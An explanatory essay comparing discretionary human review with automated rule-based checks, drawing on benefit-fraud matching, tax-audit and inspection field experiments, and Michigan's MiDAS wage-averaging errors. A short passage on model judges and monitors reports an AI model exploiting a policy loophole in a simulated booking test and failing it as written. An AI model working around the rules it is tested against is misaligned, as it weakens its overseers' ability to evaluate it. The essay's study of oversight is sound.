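# What discretionary human review catches that rule-triggered automation misses

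## How rule-triggered checks and case review work

Benefit offices, health insurers, online platforms and stock exchanges handle more cases than their staff could read closely, so they need a way to find the ones that have gone wrong. One way is a rule-triggered check, an automated test that acts on any case meeting a condition set in advance, such as an amount, a mismatch between two databases or a band of permitted prices. Another is discretionary review, in which a person examines the case and may choose what to look at, seek facts outside the record and depart from the rule's answer. Many institutions have moved work from reviewers to checks. Both methods find many of the same faults, so the effect of this move depends on unique detections, which are faults that one method finds and the other would have missed in the same case.

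Legal theory has an older version of this distinction, between rules and standards. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguished them by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, while a judge or official settles the content of a standard afterwards, knowing the facts. "No lorry over 40 tonnes on the bridge" is a rule, and "no dangerous loads" is a standard. A rule's wording usually covers some cases that its purpose does not (over-inclusiveness) and leaves out some that its purpose does cover (under-inclusiveness).

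### One claim, two systems

Ana, an invented claimant, loses a warehouse job at the end of March and claims unemployment benefit of $350 a week. She draws it for eight weeks, then finds a new job, stops claiming, and earns $1,040 a week for the remaining five weeks of the quarter. Her programme pays nothing for a week in which a claimant earns more than the weekly benefit, and Ana has followed its rules throughout.

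In July the new employer files its quarterly wage report, which gives a single figure of $5,200 for Ana. Software at the benefit office compares the report with the list of people who drew benefit in the same quarter and finds her on both. It divides $5,200 by the thirteen weeks of the quarter, gets $400, and compares that with $350. The condition holds for all eight weeks of benefit, so the software records an overpayment of $2,800 and sends Ana a demand for the money. If nobody at the office looks at the case first, this is auto-adjudication, a final decision made by software alone.

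When the same match goes to a caseworker instead, the caseworker sees a quarterly total without dates and can't tell from it whether Ana worked while she was claiming. Neither database holds her start date, so the caseworker phones the employer's payroll office and writes to Ana to ask for it. Payroll gives a date in the ninth week, Ana sends her first payslip, and the caseworker closes the case with nothing owed.

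US federal requirements are close to the caseworker's procedure. The US Department of Labor instructs states to investigate, contact the claimant promptly and verify computer matches independently before they call a payment improper. The department's later question-and-answer document, *Federal Requirements to Protect Claimant Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention*, explains that a database "hit" does not establish an overpayment, even if another database matches it. The state must try to reach both the employer and the claimant. It may not spread a quarterly total across the weeks of the quarter, as Ana's software did. It may average only within a pay period of a month or less, after further attempts to get weekly figures from both, and it must account for any start date it knows.

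The department lets states automate some non-fraud decisions. A state may issue one without further staff action if the claimant has had proper notice and has not replied, and if the employer's information is enough to establish the existence and amount of an overpayment for a given week. Agency staff must make every finding of fraud, because those findings depend on credibility and intent.

This kind of review takes time. For a claim still in payment, the state has only until the end of the week after it detects a problem, ten days at most, to find the claimant ineligible or else pay. A computer match takes a moment and covers everybody. It can also catch what a caseworker would miss. If Ana had started the new job in the third week and kept claiming, the wage match would have exposed the overlap, but her weekly forms could have looked perfectly in order, and a caseworker who read only the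 forms would have passed them.

### What a reviewer is free to do

Ana's caseworker could look for evidence and reach a different conclusion from the software's, but did not choose the case, which came up because of the match. A reviewer may have or lack each of three freedoms: to choose which cases to open, what evidence to seek and what to conclude. A reviewer who sees only flagged files can clear people whom the check wrongly caught, but will not find a bad case that the check passed. One who may not seek evidence has the same record as the software and can improve on its result only by interpreting that record better. A reviewer who may not decide the outcome can at most object to it.

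People use the phrase "human in the loop" for almost any automated process with a person in it, so readers can learn little from it about what that person is free to decide, which in some arrangements is nothing. The Dutch data protection authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions about its drivers, in a case about incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system suspended accounts on suspicion of fraud or after low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if low ratings persisted. The authority fined the company almost €825 million, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

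In other arrangements, the reviewer is free only to reach a conclusion. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives an example in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement, although the example doesn't mention the manager asking the employee why they were late.

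The ICO's consultation draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice, lists five criteria for human review. A reviewer should assess the decision while review can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The list is open-ended, but here too, none of the criteria requires the reviewer to look beyond that data or open a case that the system passed over. The test is otherwise strict, since it applies to every decision and a person who only designed the system or typed in the data does not satisfy it.

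Employers may fall short of even this. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate recruitment probably rely on solely automated decisions (quoted in Keystone Law, 2026). In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO (2026) also noted evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Dutch public bodies can have wider discretion. Government answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), a record of written questions from the lower house of parliament, describe software that selects cases by risk and an official who then makes enquiries and decides. In Minnesota, people also help select the cases. The Minnesota Unemployment Insurance Program's *Detecting and recovering benefit overpayments* describes a computer match of wages against benefits, alongside auditors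 who verify return-to-work dates, look into problems that employers raise and follow up tips from the public. A tip can therefore lead to a review of a case that the match did not flag.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, defines human oversight largely as the power to override, suspend or disregard an automated output. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds practical conditions, including written authority to override, realistic time for review, a cap on each shift's workload and plain-language reasons for each decision. Review is nominal when the reviewer lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome.

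The checklist also calls for audits of a sample of decisions, perhaps one in ten, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Random audits can substitute for the freedom to open cases, because staff fully review cases drawn by chance, including those that no check flagged. The ICO does not accept spot checks as meaningful involvement, since decisions outside the sample get no human attention. That objection concerns what the institution owes each person, but a random sample still works well for estimating how much the checks miss.

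### Error and gaming

The $2,800 demand was a false positive, meaning a sound case that a check flags. If Ana had worked from the third week and kept her benefit without any query, her case would have been a false negative, meaning a faulty case that passes. People and software both make both kinds of error.

These terms describe outcomes, and the causes vary. Error is an unintended fault, such as a mistyped date, a missing payslip or a badly drafted formula. Gaming means shaping conduct or records to satisfy a check while defeating its purpose.

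Suppose the benefit office also reimburses moving costs for people who take a job in another town. It pays claims of up to $1,000 automatically and sends anything larger to a caseworker. A claimant asks the moving company to split a $1,600 bill into two invoices, then files a claim for $900 and, a week later, another for $700. The software pays both. The figures are accurate and the software has applied its rule correctly, but the office set the threshold so that a caseworker would review a claim for $1,600, and none has. The claimant may have been entitled to the full amount, in which case the office has lost the chance to review the claim but no money. A family that really did move in two trips would leave the same record, because the record doesn't show why there were two claims.

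The office can answer with a further rule that adds up each claimant's moving claims over thirty days. The new rule catches the split claim, but it also flags the family with two trips and misses the next claimant, who waits thirty-one days between claims. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) distinguishes how detailed a legal command is from when someone supplies the detail. The distinction is useful here because the office can make its rule as detailed as it likes and will still have settled the content before it sees the conduct. A reviewer's advantage is therefore always relative to a particular rule at a particular date, since part of what caseworkers discover this year can become an automated check next year.

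### Six kinds of fault that a rule might miss

These hypotheses suggest where a reviewer might find problems that a rule misses. There is some reason to doubt each, and a case can fall under more than one. Ana's case, for example, combined a bad formula with a missing date.

1. The rule itself is wrong. Dividing a quarter's wages by thirteen gives a false answer for anyone who worked only part of the quarter, however accurate the wage report. A caseworker who handles a few dozen of these cases may notice that claimants keep sending in the same sort of payslip. A programmer who tried the formula on ten cases with known answers would notice too, and sooner. A caseworker under orders to apply the formula will simply repeat the mistake by hand.

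2. The record is false or incomplete. Somebody has to go and get the missing fact, which takes the freedom to seek evidence. The person who does so can be deceived, though, and a forged payslip that satisfies a caseworker may fail a match against tax records.

3. Meaning depends on context. A transfer of $300 into Ana's bank account could be a week's casual wages or her brother repaying a loan, and the bank statement would look identical. Asking her may resolve it. But two caseworkers who hear the same explanation may disagree about whether to believe it, so some apparent detections of this kind could turn out to be differences of opinion.

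4. Someone has fitted their conduct to the rule, as with the split invoice. Such cases do not trigger the check, because the claimant arranged them that way. If reviewers open only the files that the same check flags, they should do no better than the software here. The hypothesis is really about reviewers who can choose their cases, or who receive tips.

5. The pattern shows only across cases. Forty claims in forty names might list one bank account, with nothing odd in any single file. A caseworker who happens to process several of them may remember the number. Software that compares every claim with every other ought to do far better, once somebody has thought to make the comparison, and on this kind of fault the advantage may well lie with automation.

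6. Nobody foresaw the situation. Say a bankrupt employer's administrator pays staff in June for work they did in February, and the wage report shows June earnings for people who were out of work in June. Aristotle, in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, gave the classic account of such cases. Law has to speak in general terms, and some matters do not admit a correct general statement, so the fault lies in the nature of the subject and not in the law or the lawmaker. The remedy is to supply "what the legislator himself would have said had he been present". Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler of builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. A ruler that bends to the stone can also bend to the builder's convenience, and a reviewer with this much latitude can use it for favouritism.

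### Fixed rules, risk scores and model judges

The automated check in Ana's case was a fixed rule. A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Anyone who reads it can see why a case triggered it, and a claimant can also see how to avoid triggering it. Other automated checks work differently, so a finding about one type may not apply to another.

A risk score is a number that software computes to rank cases by how likely they are to be faulty. Ana's score might combine her industry, past claims and address changes, and she could rank high without meeting any condition that an official had written down. The office still has to choose the score that triggers action. Scores can pick up combinations that no rule-writer thought of, and a claimant will find it harder to keep a claim just below the chosen score. If the score is based on faults that staff caught in earlier years,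 it may miss the kinds they never caught.

The ICO draws a legal line in roughly the same place. A shop's terminal that rejects a type of payment card the business has chosen not to accept is applying a decision made by a human. By contrast, a lettings platform that refuses a lease after weighing a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour has itself evaluated the person. The ICO adds that the complexity of such profiling makes the result difficult for a human reviewer to explain or challenge.

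A model judge is an AI model that grades or approves the output of a person or another AI model. Unlike the fixed rule in Ana's office, it could read the letter in which she explains her start date. It still has only the record to work from unless someone gives it a way to call the payroll office, and a claimant could tailor the letter to influence it. Developers of AI systems routinely use model judges in testing, and some also run monitors, which are automated systems that watch what an AI model does and raise an alert or stop it.

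*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing AI models that carry out multi-step tasks, compares grading by code, by AI models and by people. Tests in ordinary code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can fail valid answers that depart from the expected pattern. In a simulated flight booking, for example, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic judged its solution better for the customer, though an airline might have graded it differently. Grading by AI models can handle open-ended work and nuance, but it can produce different verdicts on the same material. Developers need to calibrate it against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

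## Measuring what only a reviewer catches, and the field experiments that did

The six kinds of fault described above are guesses about where a reviewer might do better than a rule. An office can't test them from its own files, because the files hold only the faults that somebody found. If Ana's benefit office stopped sending wage matches to caseworkers and then recorded fewer overpayments, the drop could mean that claimants were reporting more accurately or that fewer people were looking for errors.

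### What ordinary records leave out

An institution learns the truth about a case only if someone chose to examine it, which economists call the selective labels problem. A tax authority, for example, finds out whether a firm evaded tax by auditing it, and has no result for the firms it didn't audit. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI*, an overview for tax authorities, warns that software trained on past audits has the same gap and can inherit the biases of earlier selections.

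The share of inspected shipments found to be fraudulent doesn't measure how many fraudulent shipments go through without an inspection. The International Growth Centre describes a risk algorithm for customs inspections in Paraguay, with results suggesting that it would raise this share from 18% to 73% and reduce full inspections by about 70%. For every 100 inspections under the old method, there would be about 30 under the new one, and they would find about 22 frauds instead of 18.

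Appeals bring in information from outside the office, but their outcomes don't reliably show how often its decisions are wrong. Suppose a check flags 1,500 cases, 600 of them (40%) wrongly. The office acts on every flag. Of the people affected, 150 appeal and 120 win. The office could report that appellants won 80% of the time, or that it had to reverse only 8% of its decisions. Both figures are correct, but neither is close to 40%. People appeal if they know they can, have the time and the paperwork, and expect to win, and those who don't appeal may have better or worse cases than those who do.

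Appeals also reveal almost nothing about false negatives. A claimant who received eight weeks of benefits she wasn't entitled to has no reason to appeal. Somebody else may report her, but tips, like appeals, come from a self-selected few. YouTube's published appeal figures have the same limit, since they concern videos it has removed.

### A random audit of the unflagged cases

Reviewers can estimate how many faulty cases an automated check misses by auditing a random sample of the cases it passes. Suppose an office handles 100,000 cases a year. Its check flags 1,500, and investigation confirms that 900 of those are faulty. Staff then review a random 2,000 of the 98,500 cases that the check passed and find that 22, or 1.1%, are faulty. At that rate, the check missed about 1,080 faulty cases.

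| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged (estimated) | about 1,080 | about 97,420 | 98,500 |

A different sample of 2,000 cases would have given a somewhat different count. The 95% range for the true rate runs from 0.69% to 1.66%, or roughly 680 to 1,640 missed faults. At the low end, a sample of this size would contain 22 or more faults only one time in forty, and at the high end it would contain 22 or fewer equally rarely. So the check caught about 45% of all the faults, though the share could be as low as 35% or as high as 57%. If the office had reviewed only the flagged cases, it would have known that three flags in five were right, but not that the check was missing about half of the faults.

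The estimate is a lower bound if reviewers overlook some faults, because it counts only the faults they recognised. If they overlook one in five, the 22 they found imply about 27 or 28 in the sample, and the estimate rises to about 1,350. The office can test its reviewers by mixing 100 of the confirmed faulty cases into the pile with the flags removed. If the reviewers find 80, the other 20 are faults that only the automated check caught. This test may still overstate the share of faults that reviewers find, because the faults the software missed, such as forty claims sharing one bank account, may be harder for a person to see than those it caught.

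Reviewers can also wrongly fault sound cases, and these errors matter a great deal when real faults are rare. If reviewers wrongly fault one sound case in 200, about ten of the 22 "faults" are not real. The lower bound therefore holds only if someone confirms each finding, for instance by getting the payslip or having a second person read the file.

Random audits catch few faults for the work they take. In this example, staff read about 91 randomly chosen files for every fault they found, while three in five flagged files were faulty. Rarer faults require larger samples. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces the same conflict on a larger scale. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study done with the agency, lists goals that compete for the same auditors: detecting as much under-reported tax as possible, maintaining an estimate for the whole population,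 sparing honest taxpayers, and spreading audits fairly across incomes. An agency that pursues only detection stops learning about the taxpayers it no longer audits. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) compared the IRS's ordinary audits with estimates of true noncompliance and found that the two did not match.

Reviewers would catch the additional 1,080 faults if they read every file, which no office can afford to do. In practice, the number they catch depends on how well they choose files. An official who is free to pick cases may find far more than one fault per 91 files, or may do no better than picking at random. Field experiments can measure how well officials choose.

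### Tax audits in Senegal

Inspectors at Senegal's tax authority used to choose every firm they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low turnover or a recent audit, but no formula. From 2018 a team of economists worked with the authority to select about half of the audit programme using a risk score. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*, a preliminary paper by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022), describes the design most fully. The design covered desk audits, in which one inspector works from the tax office, and full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may keep requesting information for up to a year. The 2019 programme alone included 1,298 firms.

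The score combined two types of warning sign. Discrepancies were conflicts between a firm's declarations and records from another source, such as sales that looked too low given its imports in the customs data. Anomalies were departures from similar firms, such as an unusually thin profit margin. The team gave discrepancies more weight, since a thin margin may only reflect a bad year or poor management. They added up the points over four years, ranked the firms in each tax centre and usually selected the highest-ranked firms, as many as the inspectors had chosen. They considered machine learning but decided against it because the authority had few digitised results from past audits to train a model on, and because they wanted a formula inspectors could understand.

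Inspectors chose firms first, without seeing the score. The trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018), shows that both methods picked the same firm in only 16 of 317 full audits and 33 of 798 desk audits. Nearly all the evasion found was therefore in firms that only one method had picked that year. The experiment compared how much each method's unique detections were worth.

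Audits chosen by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those chosen by inspectors, detected 47% less evasion and were less cost-effective, according to the current abstract of *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025). Nor did they reduce corruption, which is one of the main reasons for taking discretion away from officials. The team had planned to ask firms about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. The score changed only which firms were audited, and the same inspectors still carried out the audits, which may help explain why corruption did not fall. Firms also rated the algorithm's audits less favourably, the International Growth Centre reports.

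Other versions of the abstract give different numbers. The World Bank working paper as first listed in 2025 and the Centre for Economic Policy Research version put the gap in completed audits at 18 points and the gap in detected evasion at 89%. The later figure of 47% appears in the World Bank's January 2026 entry for the paper's data and code, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026). That month the Bank's reviewers, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), reran the code and reproduced every exhibit in the main text.

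Neither the new abstract nor the reviewers' report explains why the figure fell. One possible reason is a change of measure. The registration lists several ways of expressing the sums detected, including the raw amount, its logarithm and a similar transformation that can handle zeros. When many audits find nothing and a few find very large sums, switching measures can change a percentage a lot. A correction to the data is another possible reason.

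The results had already changed once. In 2022 Bachas and colleagues reported that the inspectors' audits brought in more in absolute terms because the firms were larger, but the difference was not statistically significant. An abstract for a talk by Brockmeyer in April 2024 described the amounts as similar, the inspectors' audits as more likely to uncover evasion, and the algorithm's as faster and needing less manpower. The 2022 paper used partial outcome data, which the team expected to replace with fuller records digitised by hand. This may explain the larger gap in the later versions. In every version, inspectors carried out fewer of the audits that the score had chosen, and their own selections did better on at least one measure of evasion, though the size of that advantage is much less certain.

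Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. In the preliminary results, only about 28% of taxpayers had customs, procurement or similar outside records. Audits selected by the score were more likely to find evasion than those selected by inspectors among firms with such records, but less likely among firms without them. The team estimates that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately.

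Two features of the experiment may make the inspectors' knowledge look better than it is. Inspectors could see which cases they had not chosen, and they had no new pay or career incentive to work equally hard on those. If an audit that never happened counts as zero evasion, some of the 47% reflects their reluctance rather than a poor choice of firm. Inspectors also preferred big firms. The firms they picked declared about 53% higher turnover on average, and in the 2022 results evasion as a share of turnover was about the same under both methods. Preferring large firms is sensible, but a programmer could easily add that preference to an automated score.

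### Factory inspections in Gujarat

In the working paper *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) compared factory inspections chosen by officials with inspections assigned at random in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state's pollution regulator had too few staff to inspect factories as often as its rules required, and its officers decided which ones to visit. Between 2009 and 2011, the researchers gave the regulator the resources to inspect half of 960 plants with high potential to pollute as often as required. The regulator had to spread the extra visits at random across that half.

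Inspections more than doubled, and inspectors found many more plants over the legal limit, but no more of the extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit. When the researchers measured emissions independently of the regulator, compliance had risen by four percentage points, on weak statistical evidence, and average pollution had not fallen significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants that had been close to the limit.

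The regulator's penalties help to explain this. It could cut off a plant's water and electricity, typically for several weeks, but it largely reserved such measures for extreme polluters. A random visit that caught a plant slightly over the limit usually led to little more than a citation. Officers chose more promising targets for their own visits. Before the experiment, about a quarter of inspections followed up an earlier violation or checked a plant's claim to have acted on one, and others responded to public complaints.

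To estimate the value of this targeting, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) built a model of the regulator's behaviour and set its main parameters using the experiment. In the model's simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned led to three times as much abatement as the same number assigned at random. The regulator concentrated inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might receive ten a year, while half the plants received less than one.

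The threefold figure therefore comes from a simulation based on an experiment, and it compares discretion with random selection. A decent risk score might also do better than random selection. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Officers who knew only roughly which plants were dirty still did far better than chance, because a few plants polluted so much more than the rest.

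### Property values in Dakar

A study of another tax in Senegal found the opposite. For *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) worked with the national tax administration on a property census of the Dakar region. Property tax there depends on the rent a building earns or could earn, and hardly any systematic records of rents exist. Officials had always gone into the field and set the values by judgement.

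The researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In one group, officials kept using their judgement. In the other, they recorded each building's features on a tablet, and an algorithm combined these with satellite imagery to predict its value. For the second group, the researchers also calculated values with a "pure rule" that used only location and built area, with no input from the officials. They then compared the values from all three methods with certified real estate assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. This gave them a benchmark independent of the officials being tested, which the Senegal audit experiment lacked.

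The algorithm that used the officials' entries cut the average error by 45%, and the pure rule cut it by 56%. The pure rule was the weaker model in theory, but it did better in the field because officials had entered wrong details about the buildings, so even a small amount of human input made the result worse.

Officials' judgement had also made the tax unfair. Owners of the cheapest fifth of properties faced an effective rate of 3.8%, while owners of the most expensive fifth faced 1.7%, though the tax code implied 4.4% and 8.6%. The algorithm raised the top fifth's rate to 5.2%, and the pure rule raised it to 6.6%. Under discretion, similar properties could get very different bills, and differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in error.

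To test whether owners of expensive houses were paying officials to record low values, Knebelmann and colleagues showed officials photographs of properties and asked for estimates, in a setting where nobody could gain from a false answer. The officials still undervalued expensive properties. They also valued the same building 31% lower when the description said its owner was retired, although retired owners in the area had neither cheaper properties nor lower incomes. The researchers conclude that most of the error came from lack of knowledge, and that more training, experience or careful selection of officials would not substantially improve the valuations.

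In a survey with hypothetical tax bills, the valuation method had no significant effect on residents' willingness to pay, and residents modestly preferred the algorithm once they heard that it made the tax more equal. The officials also supported it. Hypothetical bills are a weak test of how people will respond to real ones, but amounts paid per unit of assessment cost also rose, from 8.5 under discretion to 35 under the pure rule.

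The algorithms might have scored well on accuracy simply by copying the assessors' habits, because the researchers had calibrated them on 4,916 valuations by the same kind of assessors who supplied the benchmark. The researchers therefore checked the results on properties left out of the calibration, and rebuilt the algorithms from property values gathered in surveys. The rebuilt versions predicted less well but still did better than the officials. Each property had only one assessor, though, so any bias that the assessors shared would remain hidden. The algorithms' success also partly reflected human judgement, since they applied the knowledge of well-paid specialists to thousands of buildings that the government could not afford to send them to.

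The officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, and the gap in accuracy between the two shrank when officials met the owner or when the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that if the government particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners, it should have officials value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the algorithm alone for the rest.

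### Overriding a score in child welfare and bail

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. Software shows them a risk score for each call, which they can choose not to follow. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores, and the researchers could later compare these with the scores it should have shown.

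Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they had reason to doubt a score that didn't fit. This is close to direct evidence that reviewers caught something the software could not, because the software had no way to detect its own error. However, the study judged decisions against the corrected score, so it shows that staff resisted some wrong scores but doesn't establish that their decisions left children safer.

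Bail judges did much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. The selective labels problem is severe here because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended or missed a court date if released. The researchers developed a statistical method to estimate how the overrides compared with the algorithm despite this problem. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random.

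The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. An average across all the judges would have hidden these judges and been a poor guide to policy, since a court could restrict overrides or try to learn what the better judges do.

### Why officials did better in some settings

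Skill accounts for some of the contrast between the two Senegalese studies. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the audit inspectors as highly skilled, whereas Dakar's field officials knew little about property prices. But skill doesn't explain the variation within each study. Inspectors outperformed the risk score only among firms without outside records. Property officials generally did worse than the algorithm, and came closest to it when they had met the owner or the building was rented. In both studies, people did relatively well where they could learn something the software didn't have. The pattern is preliminary for the audits, but it fits the second kind of fault in the earlier list, a record that is false or incomplete. It also fits Allegheny County, where staff could hear the caller.

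The designers of the automated methods also had different data available. In Dakar, they could fit a formula to thousands of expert valuations. The designers of the audit score had few usable results from past audits, so they set the weights using their own judgement and international practice. Tax data can support a stronger method. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian records of audits and their outcomes to estimate that replacing the least productive 10% of audits with cases chosen by a trained algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. The estimate comes from past data, not a field trial. The International Growth Centre notes that machine learning accurately identified fake firms in an Indian state but did not necessarily improve enforcement, partly because the models had learned from proxies that did not match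 what the law could punish.

Extra information did not guarantee good judgement. The bail judges could also consider things the algorithm did not, and most of them made worse decisions when they departed from it. Dakar's officials stood in front of the buildings they were valuing and still got the values badly wrong. To find out whether its reviewers are more like the Senegalese inspectors or the typical bail judge, an institution has to measure their decisions, preferably for each reviewer separately.

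Gaming may widen the difference between the settings over time. A property owner can hardly change a building's location or built area to lower a tax bill, but a firm writes its own declarations and can more easily change what it reports. Bachas and colleagues cite earlier research in which taxpayers responded to new third-party records by shifting their evasion to items that were harder for the authority to verify. The Senegal experiment compared ways of choosing firms and was not designed to test how firms would respond, so the score might perform worse than it did in the trial if the authority kept it unchanged for years.

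## Benefit fraud systems built on a wrong rule

In the field experiments, officials kept doing the job while researchers tested an automated method alongside them. Michigan's unemployment office and Australia's benefits agency instead gave the job to software and learned the scale of its errors years later. Both systems wrongly treated a person's earnings over a long period as if they had arrived in equal weekly or fortnightly amounts.

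### From a mismatch to a penalty in Michigan

Michigan had reasons to automate. In 2010 its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. Around that time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which until August 2015 could find a claimant guilty of fraud without any staff involvement.

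A case began when a claimant's records did not match other data, such as an employer's wage report. The software then sent the claimant an online multiple-choice questionnaire. The questionnaire did not explain what had caused the flag, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeal ruling that took the claimants' allegations as true. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, led automatically to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

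People had innocent reasons for not replying. Teddy Broe, who received benefits in 2013, missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. By the time he learned that the agency said he owed more than $8,000, the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency rejected his appeal as late and seized his tax refunds, but later reconsidered and decided in his favour.

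A claimant found guilty of fraud had to repay the benefit with interest and a penalty of four times the amount. The statute allowed a penalty that large but did not require it. In a brief supporting the claimants, the Michigan League for Public Policy (2020) argued that the agency had charged everyone the maximum for years. So the agency was not using its discretion over the penalty, and the move to automatic findings had also removed judgement about intent.

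The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts the case of Grant Bauserman, who received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. In December 2014 the agency sent him two notices, finding that he had been ineligible and that he had misled it, and told him he owed $19,910. He protested on time. The agency forwarded his protest for a hearing, the hearing office sent it back, and in June 2015 the agency seized his tax refund. It eventually reviewed the information he had submitted and concluded that he had been eligible and had concealed nothing. It voided its findings almost ten months after issuing them.

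### How averaging creates earnings that never existed

Ben, another invented claimant, earns $910 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter and then loses his job. He claims $300 a week for the remaining seven weeks and truthfully reports no earnings for them. His employer reports wages of $5,460 for the quarter. Dividing that total by the quarter's thirteen weeks, as Ana's software did, gives $420 a week.

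| | Weeks 1–6, working | Weeks 7–13, claiming |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weekly wage | $910 | $0 |
| Weekly wage after averaging | $420 | $420 |
| Error | $490 too low | $420 too high |

The errors cancel out over the whole quarter, since six weeks at $490 and seven weeks at $420 both come to $2,940. But the agency checks earnings only for the weeks in which Ben claimed, and in each of those weeks the average is higher than what he earned. The same happens to most people who start or stop work during a quarter, because they claim benefit in the weeks when they earn less than their average. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every week.

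If Ben's programme, like Ana's, pays nothing for a week in which a claimant earns more than the weekly benefit, all $2,100 of his benefit becomes an overpayment. Michigan's penalty would add $8,400, bringing the total to $10,500 before interest. Ben also looks dishonest in the file, because he reported zero earnings seven times in a row and the software lists $420 for each of those weeks.

### What the state found when it reopened the cases

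The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones, starting with those the software had made alone. It found no fraud in 20,965 of those 22,427 cases, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The agency then turned to cases that the software had started but staff had played some part in. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaged quarterly wages. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information. In 7.5%, the file already contained information that had arrived after the original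 decision.

The final figures appeared in August 2017, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Referred by software to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The reversal rate for findings made by software alone fell from 93% to 85% as the number of cases reviewed grew from 22,427 to 40,195. If the larger group includes all of the first 22,427 cases and their outcomes did not change, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the 93% rate to more than 60,000 findings, which overstates the total reversed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 43,928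 findings. The agency let nearly 19,000 stand, so MiDAS did find some people whom the agency still considered fraudulent after review. The review covered only cases with a fraud finding, so it does not measure overpayments that the software missed.

We can't conclude from these rates that investigators cut the error rate in half, from 85% to 44%, because nobody assigned the cases to software or staff at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the cases with staff involvement as ones that had included contact with the claimant. The other group must have included many people who, like Broe, never saw the questionnaire. The two groups might have had different rates of real fraud regardless of who decided the cases.

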